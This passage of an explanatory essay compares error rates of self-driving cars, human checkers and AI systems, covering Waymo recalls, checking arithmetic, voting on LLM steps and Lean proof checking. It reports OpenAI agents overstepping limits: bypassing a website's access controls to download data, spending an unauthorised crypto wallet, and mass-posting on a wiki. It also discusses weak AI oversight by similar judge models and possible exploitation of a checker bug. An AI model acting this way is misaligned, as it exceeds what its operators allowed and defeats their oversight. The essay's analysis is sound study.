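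Even this small advantage is uncertain. The earlier study contained only 39 responder cases, so the gap of 12.5 percentage points can represent no more than four or five crashes. The NIEON model also reproduces the typical reactions of attentive people, and an expert who anticipated trouble earlier might do better.

Another weakness is that Waymo tested its own system. It reconstructed the crashes, built the model of the human driver used for comparison, and ran its software in its own simulator. Its choices about road friction or reaction times could favour one side without anyone cheating. The sample is also biased because it consists entirely of crashes that people had. It can show whether the software would avoid the human errors behind those crashes, but it contains no cases in which a person would drive on safely and the software would make a mistake.

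### One fault in every car

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing, drivers in both directions normally have to wait so that children can cross. Waymo's cars would slow down or stop for a bus, then drive past it while the lights were still flashing. Officials in Texas counted at least 19 violations in the first months of the 2025 school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

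NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the fault to software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025 and replaced on 5 November. No car hit anyone. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo had updated all of them by 17 November.

But the update may not have worked. On 9 November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is some evidence of improvement, but schools are closed for part of that period, and violations that nobody notices don't lead to citations.

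None of this gives an error rate, because nobody has published how often the cars met a stopped school bus. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, and Waymo's cars might do so less often. But human errors vary from driver to driver. One may not know the rule, another may be looking at a phone, and most will stop. Cars running the same software all have the same weakness at the same time. In an earlier recall of 1,212 Waymo vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) put the share with the defect at 100%.

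Cars driven by one program can have the same average error rate as cars driven by people but a greater risk of many errors at once. Suppose each of 3,000 cars meets a certain unusual situation once a year. If people drive them and each independently has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, there will be about 30 errors a year, and almost certainly between 10 and 50. If one program drives them all and has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes it fail in that situation every time, the expected number of errors is still 30, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 3,000. An insurer or a city would care about this tail risk.

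Real cases are less extreme. A car may fail only at certain distances or when other traffic blocks its view, and a company can withdraw a faulty program before all 3,000 errors happen. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since thousands of drivers can misjudge the same badly designed junction. But drivers who misjudge it once may learn, and different drivers misjudge it in different ways.

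Faults can also involve situations the cars rarely encounter. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis, all with the same fault, because some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* adds that the cars had passed ramp-closure signs. The crash rates in the tables above cover only surface streets, so they could not have revealed this fault.

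Because of these recalls, the 271 million miles are weaker evidence of how Waymo's cars will drive next month. Waymo pools the miles from all its past software because each release has too few to analyse separately. Most releases are presumably better than the one before, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a changed program is a different program, and the August 2025 release is an example. The pooled record supports more confidence in how Waymo develops and checks its software than in any particular version.

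### Incident counts for AI agents

Public records of AI agents that do office work or programming are much poorer than those of self-driving cars. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents did something their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and used the money to pay for something.

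Forlini doesn't give the total number of runs, so we can't calculate a rate from the 19 cases. The rate would be about one incident in 53,000 runs if OpenAI's agents made a million runs in that time, and about one in 53 million if they made a billion, a difference of three nines of reliability. Comparing the count with another company's would be just as uninformative, because a company with more incidents may run more agents or look harder for incidents.

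The 19 is also uncertain as a count of errors. The four cases that OpenAI added in the week of 16 October all happened in June, and it did not know about three until August or September. An automated grader had failed to flag the hospital download consistently. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, so the number of known incidents could rise even if its agents behave better. Most of the published cases come from May and June, perhaps because the agents behaved worse in those months, OpenAI ran more of them, or it searched those records more thoroughly.

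It is also unclear what should count as one incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI refers to these together as the "wiki incident". Counting each unauthorised post as an incident would give a number almost 900 times as large as the whole list of 19.

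The agents that took the hospital data and the money both questioned in their written reasoning whether they were allowed to, then went ahead. This is closer to what Reason calls a violation than to a slip, so these cases may not be errors in the sense used for drivers and should be counted separately.

OpenAI can calculate proper error rates. In a separate study, it drew a random sample of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It had five of its models write a new final reply to each and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misalignment and safety problem. The share of replies with a problem is an error rate. If one kind of problem never appeared in 100,000 replies from a model, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 33,000 for such conversations, provided the grader could recognise it.

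That figure couldn't be applied to agents, because a single chat reply gives a model far fewer chances to do harm than hours of work with internet access. OpenAI also notes that people who agreed to share their chats may have left out sensitive ones, and that the ways people use AI have changed since. For agents, a company would have to publish the number of runs and the share it had monitored, preferably along with the runs' length and the tools available. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which allowed IIHS to check its claims.

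## What checking and redundancy do to error rates

Most of the very low error rates people reach at work depend on someone catching errors in time, as flight crews and nuclear operators do. Organisations therefore often have a second person or program check the work of the first. The gain depends mostly on whether the checker tends to miss the same errors the first one makes.

### The arithmetic of a second check

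Suppose a performer errs once in 100 tasks and a checker misses one error in 10. If the checker's misses have nothing to do with the performer's errors, the share of tasks that end with an error is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. Even a mediocre checker therefore adds a full nine. But checkers also introduce errors. This one sees 99 correct results for every wrong one, and if it "corrects" just one in 1,000 of them, the final error rate doubles to about one in 500.

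The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. THERP, the method nuclear engineers use to estimate human error, represents dependence by a weight a between 0 and 1. If k is the chance that an independent checker would miss an error, the chance that the actual checker misses it is

a + (1 − a)k

The table applies THERP's weights to the example and to a checker who is 100 times as careful.

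| Dependence | Weight a | Final error rate if k is 1 in 10 | Final error rate if k is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | 1 in 690 | 1 in 1,960 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 1 in 440 | 1 in 700 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 in 180 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, using a far more careful checker hardly improves the result. No checker can cut the error rate by more than a factor of 20 under low dependence, 7 under moderate dependence or 2 under high dependence. Past a certain point, a checker who makes different errors helps more than one who makes fewer.

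These weights are guesses. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) notes that THERP's handbook recommends revising them as data become available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. Yang and Park estimated new weights using data from students who operated a simulated reactor. The weights for their eight example pairs of actions range from about 0.2 to 1. But each estimate relies on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and a pair whose actions never failed together would have had a weight of zero.

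The cause of the first error should matter too. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that people repeat errors because they still misunderstand the situation. An operator who makes a slip still understands the plant, so a further error is no more likely than before, whereas an operator who misdiagnoses the problem is likely to make further errors until new information changes their mind. In one example, operators who don't believe that the coolant level is falling would soon hear alarms as the pumps began to fail, so Whaley and Kelly treat the next action as independent. EPRI complained in 2010 that analysts usually applied the same weights whatever the cause. Under newer NRC guidance, analysts instead model how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action.

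Each extra checker is less likely to catch an error if the checkers watch over the operator's shoulder and trust one another. In such cases, SPAR-H normally requires at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for the third. Three independent checkers who each miss one error in 10 would reduce an error rate of one in 100 to one in 100,000. With SPAR-H's minimum levels of dependence, the rate would be about one in 8,000.

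### Second checks in offices and hospitals

In 2011 Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of copying 30 data sheets into a computer. The first group typed everything once. The second also typed everything once, then compared their entries with the paper by eye. The third typed everything twice, and a program marked the mismatches. The students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who didn't check at all. A program that looked only for blanks and impossible values would have missed almost all the errors.

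Double entry works because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error. If a typist gets one digit in 100 wrong and every wrong digit is equally likely, the same wrong digit will appear in both entries only about once in 90,000 digits. Real typists will do worse, because a badly written 7 can look like a 1 both times.

In a 1999 experiment by Panko, students inspected a spreadsheet with planted errors. Individuals found 63% of them and groups of three found 83%. If three people each missed 37% of the errors independently, together they would miss about 5%. The groups missed 17%, evidently because some errors were hard for everyone to find.

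Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an Australian trial that Kruse and colleagues published in 1992, wards alternated between one nurse and two. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. If the first nurse was equally careful either way, the second missed 71% of the first's errors. If a checker working independently would miss one error in 10, this corresponds to a dependence weight of about 0.68, which is stronger than the level THERP calls high dependence. But nurses may also have been less careful when they knew a colleague would check.

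Double-checking may add so little because the second nurse rarely works independently. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Policy required a double check for 3,563 of these, but the second nurse worked independently for only 36. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. Errors did not differ significantly between these checks and a single nurse's check. Because so few nurses skipped the second check when it was required, the study can't rule out a modest benefit.

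A second nurse can help much more with some errors than with others. In a small randomised trial with simulated patients, Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted a vial of the wrong drug and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. All pairs of nurses caught the wrong vial, compared with 54% of nurses working alone. Only 33% of pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% of nurses working alone. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but has to repeat the calculation to find a wrong dose.

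### A million steps without an error

Checking can be much easier with an AI system, because developers can ask the same model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes using this to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error per 1,000 moves would almost certainly make a mistake before finishing.

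The researchers' system, MAKER, treats each move as a separate task. The language model gpt-4.1-mini receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It receives none of the earlier history, so past errors in a long record can't affect its answer. The system repeats the request until one answer has come up three more times than any other, then uses the new position in the request for the next move.

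To calculate the error rate, suppose each vote is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong votes agree. For every sequence of votes in which the wrong answer gets k votes ahead, there is a mirror image in which the right answer does. The wrong sequence contains k more wrong votes than right ones, so its probability is that of its mirror image times ((1 − p)/p)^k. The chance of choosing the right move is therefore

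1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The next table shows the results when p is 99.9%, close to the model's actual accuracy when its answers were short.

| Required lead | Error rate per move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead cuts the error rate per move by a factor of almost 1,000. With 30 disks, the puzzle takes about a billion moves, and a lead of four would again give a 99.9% chance of success. A task a thousand times as long needs only about a third more votes per move. But if each call had to produce many moves, two calls would count as votes for the same answer only if their whole sequences matched, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

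This again assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that the model's reasoning sometimes went wrong, and that its answer was then very long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. They therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the format, instead of trying to repair it. This barely changed the average error rate. It did reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

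The system made every move correctly, but one clean run is weak evidence for the predicted 99.9% chance of success. By the rule of three, the error rate per move after voting could still be as high as one in 350,000, which would give a second run only about a 5% chance of success. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle is artificial, since a few lines of code can solve it. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out a known plan reliably, not whether it can devise one.

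### Steps that voting gets wrong

Voting makes results worse if the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time. With a lead of ten, this falls to less than 2%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces in each block, the puzzle takes only 195 moves. o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but once there were 12 or more pieces in each block, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time, and more votes didn't help. Because each call was given only the current position, nothing later in the run could reveal an earlier wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé did not test MAKER's rule for discarding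 suspicious answers, but they doubt that it would catch errors the model makes confidently.

Their own method, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context. It first asks for the next move several times and accepts a unanimous answer. If the answers differ, the model plans eight moves ahead from the current position and from recent ones, and LEAD chooses the current move by a vote among these plans. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With LEAD, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with up to 13 pieces per block, compared with 11 when it handled every move separately. LEAD still can't catch an error that all the initial answers share.

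Many tasks don't split into such steps. Someone has to know in advance what the steps are, and each step has to contain all the information needed to get it right. The system also has to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for a chess move but hard for a paragraph of legal advice. Voting can help an agent choose an action, but it can't undo a mistake such as sending a message to the wrong person. Strategy is also hard to check by voting, because a model that misunderstands the goal may propose the same bad plan every time.

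### Errors that AI models share

Using several different models should help reduce errors that only one of them makes. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, which suggests that a mixed group could get more of the hard moves right. In the image study by Kang and colleagues, the strongest models rarely all failed on a question that people got right.

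Language models often make the same errors on written tests. Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one collection of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

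Wrong answer keys probably account for some of this overlap, especially among the best models, which most often give the right answer. But they can't explain all of it, because several leading models gave the same wrong answer to the question about the pen in the coffee.

Voting can't correct errors that all the voters make, so even moderate overlap limits how far it can lower the error rate. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If all three fail on the same 5% of questions and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8%. With a hundred models that share those failures, the error rate would still be 5%.

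Programs that people write separately can still fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written without consulting each other. Out of a million test inputs, 1,255 made more than one version fail, far more than independent errors would produce. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

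Shared errors also make a model less effective at checking another model's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy, and that errors became more similar as models became more capable. A judge from another company may therefore not be very independent of the model it checks. Running a program's tests gives better protection because the result doesn't depend on any model's opinion. But if the same model wrote the program and the tests, it may have misunderstood the task in both.

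### Proof checkers and errors in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. A day later it withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 others, some to repair a proof or correct a statement. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up.

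The withdrawals amount to one paper in 241, or one error in 722 papers, but both figures count only errors found within a day. Nobody has a good figure for human mathematicians either. In 1995 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport cited anecdotal evidence that up to a third of papers in mathematics journals contain incorrect theorems or proofs. Such errors can last for decades. Around 1990 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, and Mikhail Kapranov published a false theorem. Carlos Simpson posted an argument against it in 1998, but Voevodsky did not accept that the theorem was wrong until 2013. Comparing Lamport's third with OpenAI's three papers does not show that the model is more reliable, because readers had had only a day to look for errors in its work.

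Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The three withdrawn papers had none. This is very weak evidence that Lean prevented errors, because a single mistake led to all three withdrawals and more than half of all the papers had no Lean code.

The main argument for Lean is how it checks proofs. Someone first translates the theorem and every step of its proof into Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, however obvious the step looks or famous the author is. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, explains in the talk *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it with other software. He describes a published paper in which one step required n − 3 to be positive, but the author had shown only that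 n was greater than 2, which allows n to be 3. Lean rejected the step, and the author added a footnote.

Such checking used to take too much work for most research. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) cites a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page. He assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long, and estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours to check a 166-page paper from OpenAI. OpenAI checked it in 17 hours. Mathematicians have begun to wait for the check before they publish. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster announced three results with Lean proofs in September but held back a fourth because Lean had not finished verifying it.

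A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's post gives a two-line version stated for natural numbers, which is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than the author intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

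Lean code may also prove something other than a paper's main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem. In December 2026 it disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the papers also claim there are infinitely many counterexamples. Readers have to check separately whether the Lean code covers that claim.

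Readers also need to know that somebody ran the check and that the proof has no gaps. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that a Lean author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and everything that builds on it will still pass the check. Some shortcuts rely on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. Running the check can also be difficult. Xena's post says its writer couldn't compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

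The kernel can have bugs too, and Lean's developers have fixed one that affected its soundness. A human mathematician's error is very unlikely to coincide with such a bug. But a model trained to produce anything that Lean accepts may learn to exploit the bug, and its errors are then no longer independent of the checker's. Running the proof through a separately written kernel reduces this risk, since the same exploit would have to work on both.

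Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The post treats the proof itself as the best evidence that the definitions are right. An error in one of them would probably leave some group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.
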